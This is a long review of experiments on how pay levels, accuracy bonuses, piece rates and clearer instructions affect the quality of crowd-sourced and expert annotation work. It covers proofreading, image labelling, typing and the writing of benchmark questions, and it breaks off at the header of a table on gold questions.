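Workers guess their own chances of approval and of earning a bonus, and both chances rise with quality. Suppose a worker thinks careful reading would raise the chance of approval from 88% to 96% but take extra time that the worker values at ten cents. At a flat rate of 50 cents, careful reading adds only four cents to expected pay, so it isn't worthwhile until the rate is higher, such as $1.50, where it adds 12 cents. If the client guarantees approval, it adds nothing at either rate. Even then, a $1 accuracy bonus makes careful reading worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the bonus by more than ten percentage points.

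Clients can apparently remove most of workers' risk of losing their pay and still give them a reason to be careful. In the proofreading experiment, a guaranteed base with an accuracy bonus cost 96 cents a worker and showed no significant loss of quality. Clients often defend rejecting work as the only protection against carelessness, although it leaves honest workers at risk of going unpaid.

In a further experiment with 451 workers, the size of the bonus mattered more than the target, as long as the target seemed attainable. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found an average of 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar. They did better with a target of 25% or 75% of the errors that others had found, though the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

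Vague targets also made people work harder. The article contained 20 errors, so a target of "25%" meant finding five, but workers given the percentage found 1.9 more errors than workers whose target was five. Those given the percentage did not know how many errors the article contained and may have kept looking to be safe. A client who exploits this gets extra work without paying for it.

These findings help explain earlier disappointments with bonuses. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 ways of motivating workers, and most made little difference. According to Ho and colleagues, the study's accuracy bonuses were only three cents on top of base pay of 30 cents. Two schemes did better, according to an extract in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One penalised workers who disagreed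 with the others, and the other tied pay to how well workers predicted the others' answers. Each raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08.

In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Their smallest bonus was four times the base pay of one cent, and they had no group without a bonus, so they could not tell whether bonuses worked at all. Changing the bonus between two similar tasks did affect both quality and effort. Workers apparently judged the second offer against the first, much as anchoring would predict.

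### When extra effort helps

Ho and colleagues then tried the $1 bonus on three other tasks. In one, workers decided whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. In the other two, they typed out handwritten passages or short recordings of speakers with heavy accents.

| Task | Result without a bonus | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
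| Proofreading | Fewer errors found | Yes, by 0.42 errors a minute | 1.3 more errors found out of 20 |
| Comparing images | Fewer correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers a minute | Better than every other form of pay tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | 95.2% of words correct | No clear link | At most a small effect |
| Transcribing speech | 75.4% of words correct | No clear link | No significant effect |

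The bonus improved work only on tasks where spending more time was associated with better results, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. The handwriting task left little room for improvement. Workers could have done much better on the recordings, but listening harder apparently did not help those who could not make out an accent.

The link between time and quality is only a correlation, since careful people may both take longer and do better for other reasons. Clients can still use it by running a small pilot at a flat rate, comparing time with accuracy, and offering a bonus only if the slower workers do better. Clearer instructions can also raise accuracy, and an experiment at Oxford compared them with a bonus.

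Ho and colleagues also used the image task to test whether workers were responding to generosity. They randomly assigned 800 people to four offers and found that an unexpected $1 had about the same effect as $1 announced in advance, which counts against gratitude as the explanation for the improvement. But in an earlier experiment on oDesk, a market for longer jobs, people who accepted work at $3 an hour and then learned they would get $4 did better than people who knew about the $4 from the start. A surprise may matter more in a three-hour job than in one that takes about nine minutes.

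### Pay that workers regard as fair

Workers may also care whether their pay is fair, apart from what it can buy. Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work*, offered 152 American workers either 40 cents or $1 for a session expected to last eight minutes. These rates came to $3 and $7.50 an hour, below and above the $6 that workers then typically considered fair. In one task, workers had two minutes to click a green button as often as they could while it changed places with two others. The second task tested attention by telling them, in the middle of a paragraph, to ignore the question below and click the title instead. Afterwards, they rated how fair their pay was on a five-point scale.

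Workers considered the higher rate fairer (an average of 3.59, compared with 2.92), but it did not improve their performance on either task. At a given rate of pay, workers who rated their pay one point fairer made 5.6 more clicks on average (the overall average was about 147). Ye and colleagues conclude that higher pay increased clicks indirectly, by making the pay seem fairer.

That conclusion is easy to overstate. By the study's estimates, the higher rate added about four clicks through perceived fairness and removed about eight in other ways, leaving a net loss of about four. Neither the eight-click reduction nor the net loss was statistically significant. Workers also rated the fairness of their pay after finishing, so some may have called it fair because they had done well.

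The workers on the higher rate felt better paid, which raises a doubt about anchoring. By 2017, many workers may have had a going rate in mind and no longer relied on the client's price to judge what the work was worth. Ye and colleagues later raised everyone's pay to $7.50 an hour, so no one was left on the low rate they had tested.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed. Higher flat pay gives workers a reason to be careful only if they think careless work might be rejected. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier experiments already knew what clients would accept, because the tasks were easy or came with extra instructions. Their own proofreaders had no such guidance, so higher pay gave them a reason to work more carefully to avoid rejection. Accuracy bonuses do not depend on this uncertainty, but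 some may have been too small for workers to notice.

The effect of pay also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which concluded that payment by results improves average performance where effort helps, as in memory and clerical tasks. A researcher who tested bonuses only on handwriting would conclude that they fail, even though they improve proofreading.

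The studies also differ in what they measured. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, tested effort and attention among workers recruited for legal research and found that both the level and the structure of pay had substantial effects. Auer and colleagues counted how many of five attention checks workers passed, but the average was already about 4.5, which left little room for improvement. Mao, Horvitz and colleagues (2013) found that clients can use pay to trade quality for speed. Measuring only accuracy would make such a trade look like a failure, even if the client wanted speed.

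Some of the conflict may be due to chance. Ho and colleagues had about 167 workers in each group and only just detected the improvement of 1.3 errors. The experiment by Ye and colleagues was half that size, so it could easily have missed an effect that small.

### Who takes the task and who comes back

Flat pay also had weak effects because most of these experiments judged the work of people who had already accepted the task. Auer and colleagues followed 359 Americans for longer, hiring them to fill in a half-hour questionnaire and inviting them to repeat it about a month later. The first session paid 50 cents, $1 or $2, and the second paid one, two or four times as much. Workers knew both pay rates from the start.

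Pay had no convincing effect on the quality of the answers overall, although workers on higher starting pay answered the personality questions somewhat more consistently the second time. Pay had a large effect on who came back for the second session. The table shows four of the nine groups, each of which began with 40 people. The last column shows each group's total pay, before platform fees, divided by the number of people who completed both sessions.

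| First payment | Second payment | People who returned | Cost per person who completed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 7 (18%) | $3.36 |
| $0.50 | $2 | 20 (50%) | $3.00 |
| $2 | $2 | 18 (45%) | $6.44 |
| $2 | $8 | 28 (70%) | $10.86 |

When people were paid 50 cents for each of two questionnaires, so few returned for the second that each complete pair cost more than it did with a second payment of $2. A labelling project that also has to train replacements would have even more reason to pay people to stay.

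The lowest-paid workers also felt they had less choice about taking part. Auer and colleagues conclude that workers are vulnerable to exploitation because they have little power to negotiate. In 2010, Horton and Chilton estimated that the median worker on the platform would accept as little as $1.38 an hour. If people who need the money do careful work at very low rates, a client cannot treat good labels as evidence of fair pay.

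Higher advertised pay can also change who applies. Experiments with data-entry workers test this more directly. On an open platform, the change may be for the worse. Some workers warn that very high pay attracts spammers, and that attentive workers then have to rush before the spammers take all the tasks. Paying more for particular experience also tempts workers to lie about having it. Beck describes a study by Chandler and Paolacci in which about twice as many workers said they had an autistic child when the task was only for such parents. A client who pays more for nurses or lawyers would need to check credentials or test the relevant skill.

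Researchers now disagree about how much of the blame for bad data belongs to workers and platforms. *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) places the responsibility on those who design the studies and recruit the participants. *Are We The Baddies* (2025) goes further, arguing that researchers who pay badly may be getting the data they deserve, because adequate pay shows participants that their answers have value. This is plausible, but the experiments provide better evidence that higher pay improves retention than that it improves accuracy.

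### Experts, long projects and sensitive material

Different factors limit quality in expert work than in these tasks. A bonus did not help people who could not understand an accent, and it would presumably do as little for a doctor who cannot interpret a blurred scan. It might help with the parts of expert work that depend on effort, such as reading a long record to the end. But a $1 bonus on a 50-cent task is not enough evidence to set the size of an expert's bonus. If a bonus must be twice base pay to work, a specialist earning $150 an hour would need an extra $300 an hour. Most of that money would be wasted if a smaller share is enough, or if professional pride already ensures care.

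Long projects also change the incentives. Part of the effect of higher flat pay seems to come from workers' uncertainty about what the client will accept, and that uncertainty probably fades as they get to know the client. Workers also have more time to learn, get bored or become loyal. Auer and colleagues ran two sessions a month apart, which is closer to a long project than a single short task is, but the two sessions total only about an hour's work.

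Proofreading, clicking buttons and comparing pictures involve neither distressing material nor private records. In the logs of Hara and colleagues, tasks that required workers to qualify for adult content had a median wage of $4.25 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks open to everyone. The difference may be compensation for unpleasant material, but it may equally reflect the particular clients or tasks. Retention is also a doubtful measure of success when the material is harmful, because pay that brings people back to a questionnaire could also keep them reading violent posts after they would otherwise have stopped.

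### Undisclosed use of AI

The pay experiments described here took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, researchers could assume that workers had to put in more effort to get more answers right. A crowd worker can now paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer without telling the client.

Chatbots weaken the case for accuracy bonuses. Suppose careful reading takes 90 seconds and gives the right label 90% of the time, while a chatbot takes 15 seconds and is right 85% of the time. For a worker who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, the 75 seconds saved are worth 25 cents. The bonus would have to exceed $5 per correct label before careful reading paid better. If the chatbot is more accurate than the worker, the bonus gives the worker a reason to use it.

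Higher flat pay could either reduce or increase chatbot use. Someone earning $2 an hour has an obvious reason to triple their output with a chatbot. A better rate might weaken that incentive, but it might also attract people who plan to automate the work. The older experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

Chatbot use also makes the usual checks less informative. Workers who use the same chatbot will tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their labels are correct. The pilot test that Ho and colleagues recommend is also harder to interpret, because a fast, accurate worker may be using a model.

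Workers who use AI to complete their tasks may do little harm in some cases. If the client only wants correct transcriptions, a good machine transcription will do, though the client could have bought it for less. The harm is greater when the client wants a human opinion of a chatbot's answers, because a worker who pastes those answers into another chatbot submits its output instead of their own judgment.

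## An image-labelling experiment: clearer rules against an accuracy bonus

The Mechanical Turk experiments mainly varied pay, while Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, varied both pay and instructions. They hired 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Each annotator saw the same 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half of the entrances were barrier-free. The photographs showed public, mostly commercial buildings, so the data were not sensitive in either sense.

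Laux and colleagues borrowed the distinction between rules and standards from legal theory. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies in advance what is required, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that judgement to whoever applies it. The researchers randomly gave each annotator full rules, incomplete rules or a general standard, and these instructions stayed on the screen throughout the task.

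The full rules required an entrance without steps but accepted a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm. Annotators could judge the height by eye, deciding whether the picture showed a stair or "a mere doorstep or curb". Ramps had to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. The incomplete rules allowed "a small doorstep or curb" where technically necessary, gave no height and did not mention handrails. The standard required only that entrances be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".

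Half of the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten answers, picked at random from their 100, were correct. The researchers could check the answers because every photograph already had a reference label. A commercial client would have to rely on gold questions, whose answers are known in advance, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offers some support for this. Among 90 Prolific annotators working for performance bonuses, those who got every gold question right were also more accurate on the other items.

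### Accuracy and time

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Not significantly different from full rules |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Full rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 |

Full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the standard, cutting errors by over 40%. The bonus raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Incomplete rules took about as long to apply as full ones but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points over the standard, so most of the benefit of full rules came from the details that the incomplete rules left out.

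Those details mattered most for entrances with barriers. Annotators labelled 60% of these correctly under the standard and 76% under full rules, while accuracy on barrier-free entrances was at least 86% in every group. An AI system trained on labels made under the standard might miss barriers, which is the worse mistake for somebody in a wheelchair.

The bonus made a significant difference only to annotators with full rules. James writes that the effect of bonuses depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. That would explain this result, since extra care helps little if an annotator does not know what to look for. But each of the six groups had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect among annotators without full rules.

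In Laux and colleagues' regression, instructions mattered about three times as much as education and about six times as much as prior annotation experience. The first version of the paper, *The Economics of Human Oversight* (December 2023), gives figures in similar ratios: 10 points for full rules, 2.7 for a university degree and 1.6 for experience. The bonus was worth 1.0 point, which was not significant, but that regression held time per image constant and so left out any benefit the bonus had from making people work more slowly.

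The researchers assigned instructions at random but could not assign degrees or experience, so the comparison is only rough. They also recorded experience only as yes or no, so someone who had once labelled a few pictures counted the same as a professional. The ratios don't measure the value of a radiologist's training, but they are a reason to doubt that general annotation experience deserves much extra pay for a task that a short list of rules can describe.

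### The price of an extra correct label

With 100 images, one percentage point of accuracy is one more correct label. An annotator who is right 80.1% of the time has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight of the ten sampled answers right. If that chance held for the whole bonus group, the cost would be:

0.68 × £3 = £2.04 per annotator

£2.04 ÷ 1.9 = £1.07 per extra correct label

If everyone had earned the bonus, each extra correct label would have cost £1.58. Most of the money paid for accuracy that the client would have had anyway, because an annotator who stayed at 78.2% accuracy would still have earned the bonus about 62% of the time. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller bonus might have been better value.

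The researchers did not measure the cost of writing the rules. Suppose a specialist charges £400 to turn a building code into instructions. On a project of 10,000 labels, an improvement of 10.7 percentage points yields 1,070 more correct labels, at about 37 pence each. On 100,000 labels, each additional correct label costs less than four pence, compared with £1.07 under the bonus. The rules become cheaper than the bonus at about 3,500 labels. They also slow annotators down, but at £12 an hour, the extra 0.39 seconds per image adds only about a penny to the cost of each additional correct label.

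In the first version of their paper, Laux and colleagues estimated that, at a wage of $5 an hour, labelling 1,000 images would cost $3.50 under the standard, $4 with full rules and $7.10 with full rules and a bonus. They treated the bonus as a 50% rise in the hourly wage, but annotators in the experiment could earn a bonus of £3 per 100 images, or £30 per 1,000. They greatly underestimated the cost of the bonus, though their conclusion that rules are more cost-effective holds.

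### What the annotators earned

The base pay is uncertain. Laux and colleagues quote an announcement to annotators that gives it as £4.50 an hour, but elsewhere they write that participants received £4.50 for completing the study, which took 4.68 minutes on average. If £4.50 was the fee for the whole task, the hourly wage was:

£4.50 ÷ (4.68 ÷ 60) = about £58 an hour

That is an upper limit. The labelling alone takes 4.67 minutes at the average of 2.8 seconds per image, so the 4.68 minutes apparently leave out the time spent reading instructions and answering questionnaires. If those took another five minutes, the wage would be about £28 an hour. If £4.50 was instead an hourly rate, each person earned about 35 pence for the labelling, and the bonus was more than eight times as large. Laux and colleagues describe the bonus as two-thirds of base pay, which fits a fixed fee. The first version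 has the same ambiguity, with £6 in place of £4.50.

We can learn little about raising low pay from either reading. If the pay was a fixed fee, the annotators were well paid before any bonus. If it was an hourly rate, they were badly paid, but the bonus was far larger relative to their pay than most clients would offer. In both cases, the researchers tested a reward for accuracy and did not compare a low flat wage with a higher one. They nevertheless present the results as an argument for fair-wage policies, and suggest that an equivalent rise for annotators on less than $2 an hour would cost little more than a dollar an hour. Such a rise would be easy to defend as fair, but this experiment doesn't show that it would improve the labels.

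The accuracy of the best group is also in doubt, since it is 87.5% in the abstract and 86.7% in the body of the paper. The higher figure may be left over from the first version, where it also appears. The difference changes the estimated effect of the bonus. If half of the people with full rules were offered the bonus, the abstract's figure implies that the other half averaged 83.7% and the bonus added 3.8 points, while the body's figure implies 84.5% and 2.2 points.

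### Rules that were also the answer key

One of the researchers had made the reference labels by applying the full rules, so annotators given those rules knew the criteria for a correct answer, while the others had to guess them. Somebody working under the general standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail, since a wheelchair user could get in without help, but the researchers would have marked that answer wrong. A second researcher agreed with the reference labels on all 20 images used as a check, but that shows only that the two applied the definition consistently.

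Laux and colleagues reply that people who had the full rules still made mistakes, that everyone working on accessibility should use the same definition, and that they took theirs from German building guidance. These are good reasons to use the rules as a definition, but they do not show how much of the rules' benefit came from clear writing and how much from knowing the answer key. The researchers could have separated the two by asking wheelchair users to judge the entrances independently and comparing all three groups' labels with those judgments.

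Whatever caused the gap in accuracy, people without the full definition stood to earn less. An annotator who labelled 75% of the images correctly, about the average under the standard, had roughly a 53% chance of earning the £3 bonus. An annotator who labelled 86.7% correctly had about an 86% chance. The offer was therefore worth about £1.58 to the first annotator and £2.59 to the second, and much of the difference came from what the client had told them.

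In *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), a peer-reviewed commentary in *Big Data & Society*, Laux argues that developers have an economic reason to invest in both pay and instructions, and that annotation standards should be based on tests of how instructions are written. Such tests would be more convincing if the correct answers came from people who had not written the instructions.

### Do clearer instructions help elsewhere?

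Annotators regard instructions as part of their working conditions. Laux and colleagues found that 56% of people with full rules said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 40% of those with incomplete rules and 43% of those with the standard. People with full rules also reported trouble with fewer images (14, compared with 16 and 18). Partnership on AI, an industry-funded non-profit, lists unclear instructions alongside poor pay among the problems data workers face. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 298 professional annotators for *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* and found that poor instructions were the most common cause of problems at work, ahead of trouble concentrating.

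The same researchers tested whether longer instructions would help. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations, using 168 words of text, 446 words of text, or 961 words with example pictures. Crowd workers could do the task, though it was closer to specialist work than judging doorways. The longer text alone made no significant difference, although the professionals in the survey had expected it to. Adding pictures to it reduced severe errors, such as missing an instrument, by a median of 34% across the five providers. Clients who receive poor labels may therefore gain little from writing longer instructions without pictures.

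Better instructions also improved label quality much more than a second check did. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal checks at four annotation companies, where experienced staff correct the work before delivery. The checks changed the median quality score by less than 2% when the checkers had the longer instructions, and did little better with the short ones. The researchers judged that improving the instructions required few resources. The study does not independently confirm the 2022 result, because both papers use the same collection of surgical images and apparently the same 708 crowd workers.

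Written rules are not always enough to help annotators catch errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that did not meet the definition of a valid figure, even though the definition was at the bottom of every screen. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of annotators did not improve accuracy. The incentive was weak, since someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. But Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and found the task too hard.

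### Training and feedback

Annotators can learn what a definition means by discussing their mistakes. For *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200 for about $1 an item. They received corrected labels after each batch, and their agreement rose from 61% in the first to 86% in the last. In the pilot for *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two experienced English teachers, both co-authors, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches. Their agreement on the type of error rose from 63% to 69% and then to 76%.

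Neither project had a comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), who identified attempts at social influence, became faster and more confident as they worked.

Explaining the task in a meeting also seems to help. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students in political science earned €25 an hour dividing citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. After such a meeting, a measure of their disagreement about where to divide the text fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

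Direct contact with the client may matter as much as the form of pay, but the two often go together. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote conversations for testing chatbots over about a year. IBM's own annotators earned an hourly wage and received feedback directly from the researchers. External annotators earned a fee per task and received feedback through an intermediary. The internal group produced better conversations, though fewer and less varied ones. Because the groups differed in both pay and feedback, the study cannot separate the effects of the two on quality.

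Good instructions are still useful when a client replaces some annotators with AI. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared language models given only a brief description of the task with models also given the guidelines written for human annotators. The guidelines substantially improved every model's labels on every dataset tested. A client can therefore spread the cost of writing guidelines over human and AI labelling.

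## Hourly pay, piece rates and bonuses: data-entry workers and expert question writers

People who accept an hourly wage may differ from people who prefer a piece rate, so a gap in their output does not show how the form of pay affects effort. Herbst (2026) ran an experiment in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* that separates moral hazard, where the same person works less hard for an hourly wage, from adverse selection, where hourly pay attracts people who would produce less under any scheme. The distinction matters to employers because closer supervision can reduce idleness but cannot change who took the job.

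### The experiment step by step

Herbst hired 3,030 people on Prolific to type sentences for five minutes, a task that was not sensitive. Herbst advertised pay of $1 plus three cents for each correct sentence. Workers learned they were in an experiment only after finishing.

1. A control group of 302 people could work only for the piece rate of three cents a sentence.
2. Everyone else chose between the piece rate and a fixed sum. Herbst picked the sum at random from 17 amounts between 10 cents and $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour.
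3. After people had chosen, but before they started typing, Herbst raised the pay of some who had accepted a lower wage to $21 an hour, again at random.

Everyone also kept the advertised $1, worth $12 an hour, so nobody worked for $1.20 an hour alone.

The surprise raises make adverse selection measurable. People who accepted $3 and people who accepted $21 would normally differ both in who they are and in what they earn. Once both groups earn $21, any gap in output comes from the kind of worker each offer attracted.

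Moral hazard requires a comparison with the control group. Because Herbst assigned the offers at random, people with a choice would have produced as much on average as the control group if they had all worked for the piece rate. Any shortfall must come from those who took the hourly wage:

effect of hourly pay on those who accept it = (average output with a choice − average output without a choice) ÷ share who accept

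Economists call this the treatment-on-the-treated effect. Suppose that workers without a choice produce $8.00 worth of typing an hour. Among workers with a choice, 40% take the hourly wage and produce $6.80, while 60% keep the piece rate and produce $8.40. Their overall average is $7.76, so:

($7.76 − $8.00) ÷ 0.40 = −$0.60

Hourly pay therefore reduces the output of those who accept it by 60 cents an hour. They produce $1.60 an hour less than the piece-rate workers, but the other $1.00 is due to adverse selection. Even on a piece rate, they would have produced $7.40 an hour, a dollar less than the others. An employer who compared the two groups would greatly exaggerate the effect of hourly pay on effort.

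The formula assumes that being offered a choice does not itself change how people work. Herbst's own estimate uses a regression to apply the same reasoning to all 17 offers at once.

### What hourly pay changed

Workers typed an average of 19.45 correct sentences in five minutes, worth $7.00 an hour at the piece rate. Herbst estimates that hourly pay lowered the value of their output by 61 cents an hour, or 8.74% of the mean, which is about 1.7 fewer correct sentences in five minutes. The estimated fall in all sentences typed, right or wrong, was about 1.4, so hourly workers mainly typed less rather than making many more mistakes. Adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics reduces the estimated loss to 48 cents, or about 7%.

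The surprise raises revealed clear adverse selection. Everyone in this table earned $21 an hour:

| Hourly wage originally accepted | Value of output per hour |
|---|---|
| $1.20 to $3.00 | $4.62 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $6.04 |
| $10.80 to $21.00 | $6.56 |

When the hourly wage offer was 10% higher, the marginal worker (someone who would have refused the lower offer) produced more, by 1.90% of mean output. The average output of all hourly workers rose by half as much, 0.95%, so an employer who raised wages by 10% purely to attract better typists would lose money.

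The raises had no detectable effect on output. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, doubling the hourly wage would have raised output by only about 1.4%. This is strong evidence that higher flat pay does not increase effort in a short typing task. In the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, workers who were unsure what the client would approve did better for an extra dollar.

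Adverse selection also hurts workers who want a predictable income. An employer who offers a wage equal to average output attracts mostly people who produce less than that. If the employer then cuts the wage, the most productive of them leave. Herbst estimates that 55% of workers would accept an hourly wage below the value of their output, but that only 49% would find hourly work in a competitive market.

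### Setting pay by CV

An employer might try to avoid adverse selection by basing pay on applicants' records. Herbst knew how many Prolific tasks each person had completed and whether they were employed or studying. Once the regression controlled for when people did the task, adding this information reduced the selection effect by less than 1%. Workers apparently knew something about their own productivity that their records did not show.

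Experience predicted output only weakly. Each additional 1,000 completed tasks was associated with about 18 cents more output an hour, or 2.6% of the mean, and the average worker had completed about 1,280 tasks. This would justify only a small premium for experience. Age and sex also predicted output, with younger people and women typing more, but few people would think it fair to base pay on either.

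For typists, a short paid trial would be a better basis for pay than a CV. But the experiment does not show that CVs are useless for hiring experts, whose skills, such as reading a scan, take much longer to learn than copying a sentence. Herbst did not test degrees or professional qualifications, and the Prolific record counts tasks of every kind, not years of typing.

Correct work is also much easier to recognise in data entry. Herbst's piece rate paid only for correct sentences, so rushing was worthwhile only if it produced more of them. A client who pays for every label, right or wrong, lacks this protection. Clients may be unable to spot careless expert judgements at all, which could make moral hazard worse, although professional pride may reduce it. Five minutes is also too short for workers to get bored or worry about losing a regular job. Herbst therefore limits the estimates to data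 entry and similar clerical work.

### Paying scientists to write and check questions

Questions for scientists are harder to check than typed sentences. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine. One specialist wrote each question and two others tried to answer it in turn, with a revision in between. Three skilled non-experts then tried it with access to the web.

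*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contributors earned about $95 an hour on average, under a scheme that relied heavily on bonuses. Non-experts, for example, could earn large bonuses for correct answers. A question took roughly 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each expert to check and 20 minutes for each non-expert to attempt. That makes two hours of work, or about $190 a question. A writer who produced ten questions in five hours would have earned about $475 at the average rate, but because of bonuses, two writers who worked the same number of hours could earn different amounts.

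Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports accuracy of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. But the 65% is the experts' accuracy on all the questions that the writers submitted. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions because both experts had answered them correctly, or because one had and the other had made a clear mistake.

The experts admitted to a mistake in about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the writer. If those cases are counted as agreement, they agreed with the writer 74% of the time. A writer whose bonus depends on experts' answers would lose money on about nine checks in 100 because of the expert's mistake. The remaining 26% of checks includes questions that were wrong or ambiguous, for which withholding a bonus would be reasonable.

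The bonus gave the non-experts little financial reason to work hard. Their research raised their chance of a correct answer only about nine percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question. If they valued their time at $30 an hour, the bonus would have had to exceed $190 to justify the effort financially. They may have worked hard because they overestimated their chances, but many were also interested in the problems.

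AI scores on GPQA are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3% on the Diamond questions, and a second testing firm has stopped running them on new models because scores are so high, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page.

### Rewarding questions that are hard but fair

Two of the GPQA researchers had earlier worked on *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with a similar aim. The team hired 22 freelancers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write questions about long articles. Writers earned a bonus when most readers with unlimited time answered a question correctly but most readers with 45 seconds got it wrong. Combining these conditions gave writers a reason to avoid both ambiguous and easy questions. Writers earned $21.05 an hour on average, and about half of the final questions met both conditions.

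The readers had bonuses of their own:

| Task | Base pay | Bonus | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 45 seconds each | $2.25 | 20 cents for each correct answer | Just over $17 |
| 20 questions on one article, no time limit | $6.50 | 50 cents for each question where the answer and a judgement of the question's clarity both matched the majority | $15.96 |

The average bonus for the untimed task was $8.13, more than the base pay. The bonus rewarded accuracy, and someone who matched the majority on all 20 questions earned $16.50 in total. If they took 90 minutes instead of the usual 50 to 60, they earned $11 an hour, which was below the average hourly pay.

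*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) paid freelancers partly by how well they persuaded other people. The freelancers argued for right and wrong answers without knowing which were which, and five judges considered each question. They earned $18 a passage, plus 10 cents for each judge who chose their argument for a right answer and 50 cents for each who chose their argument for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

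Suppose that a writer argues for seven right answers and seven wrong ones. Each right answer persuades four judges, and each wrong answer persuades one:

$18 + (28 × $0.10) + (7 × $0.50) = $24.30

In practice, bonuses ranged from $2.90 to $15.30 a passage, so total pay ranged from $20.90 to $33.30. Writers' skill presumably explained some of this difference, but some must have depended on which answers they had to defend.

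Bonuses for expert work can exceed base pay. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems understand AI research papers, paid experts 30 yuan for each question they wrote, plus a bonus of 30 or 60 yuan for good work. Experts could earn up to 90 yuan for a question, three times the base rate.

### Rewarding the better of two reviewers

A prize can encourage the wrong kind of question. Humanity's Last Exam, another test of expert knowledge, offered contributors a $500,000 prize pool and limited checking to about five minutes a question. A later audit found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions conflicted with published research. Jin and colleagues blame the incentives, because writers were rewarded for questions that AI models got wrong and reviewers had no incentive to check for longer. The five-minute limit might have caused many of the errors however the reviewers were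 paid.

For their own test, which covers 261 specialised subjects, Jin and colleagues paid two reviewers to assess each question separately. The reviewer who produced the better assessment earned a bonus, but only if it met a minimum standard. Without that standard, both reviewers could do as little as possible and one would still win. The bonus must satisfy:

bonus > extra cost of careful work ÷ smallest increase in the chance of winning

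Jin and colleagues prove that a reviewer who compares only money and effort will choose to be careful if the bonus is large enough. If careful work takes an extra $20 worth of time and raises the chance of winning the bonus by at least 25 percentage points, any bonus above $80 is enough.

The proof holds only if extra care improves a reviewer's chance of winning against any opponent. A new reviewer paired with a leading specialist may have almost no chance of winning even with extra care, in which case no realistic bonus would encourage it. The contest also leaves one reviewer without a bonus even when both work carefully. Jin and colleagues audited 5 to 10% of approved questions and penalised both reviewers when they found a flaw, so a careful reviewer could lose money because of a careless partner.

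### Gold questions and the theory of bonuses

Gold questions allow an employer to judge annotators without making them compete. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models the relationship as a game. The employer first sets the base pay, the bonus and a pass mark. The annotator then decides how often to pay attention, weighing the expected pay against the effort. In one version of the model, annotators label an item properly when they pay attention and toss a coin when they do not. The employer cannot observe attention but can see how many gold questions the annotator got right.

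A few checks can influence a whole batch because the annotator does not know where they are. Someone who pays attention to 90% of items will get 95% of clear gold questions right, since half of the coin tosses also succeed. Someone who pays attention to half will get 75% right. Suppose that the extra attention costs the annotator $5 worth of effort over the whole batch:

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | Attentive annotator passes | Half-attentive annotator passes | Bonus needed |
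|---|---|---|---|---|
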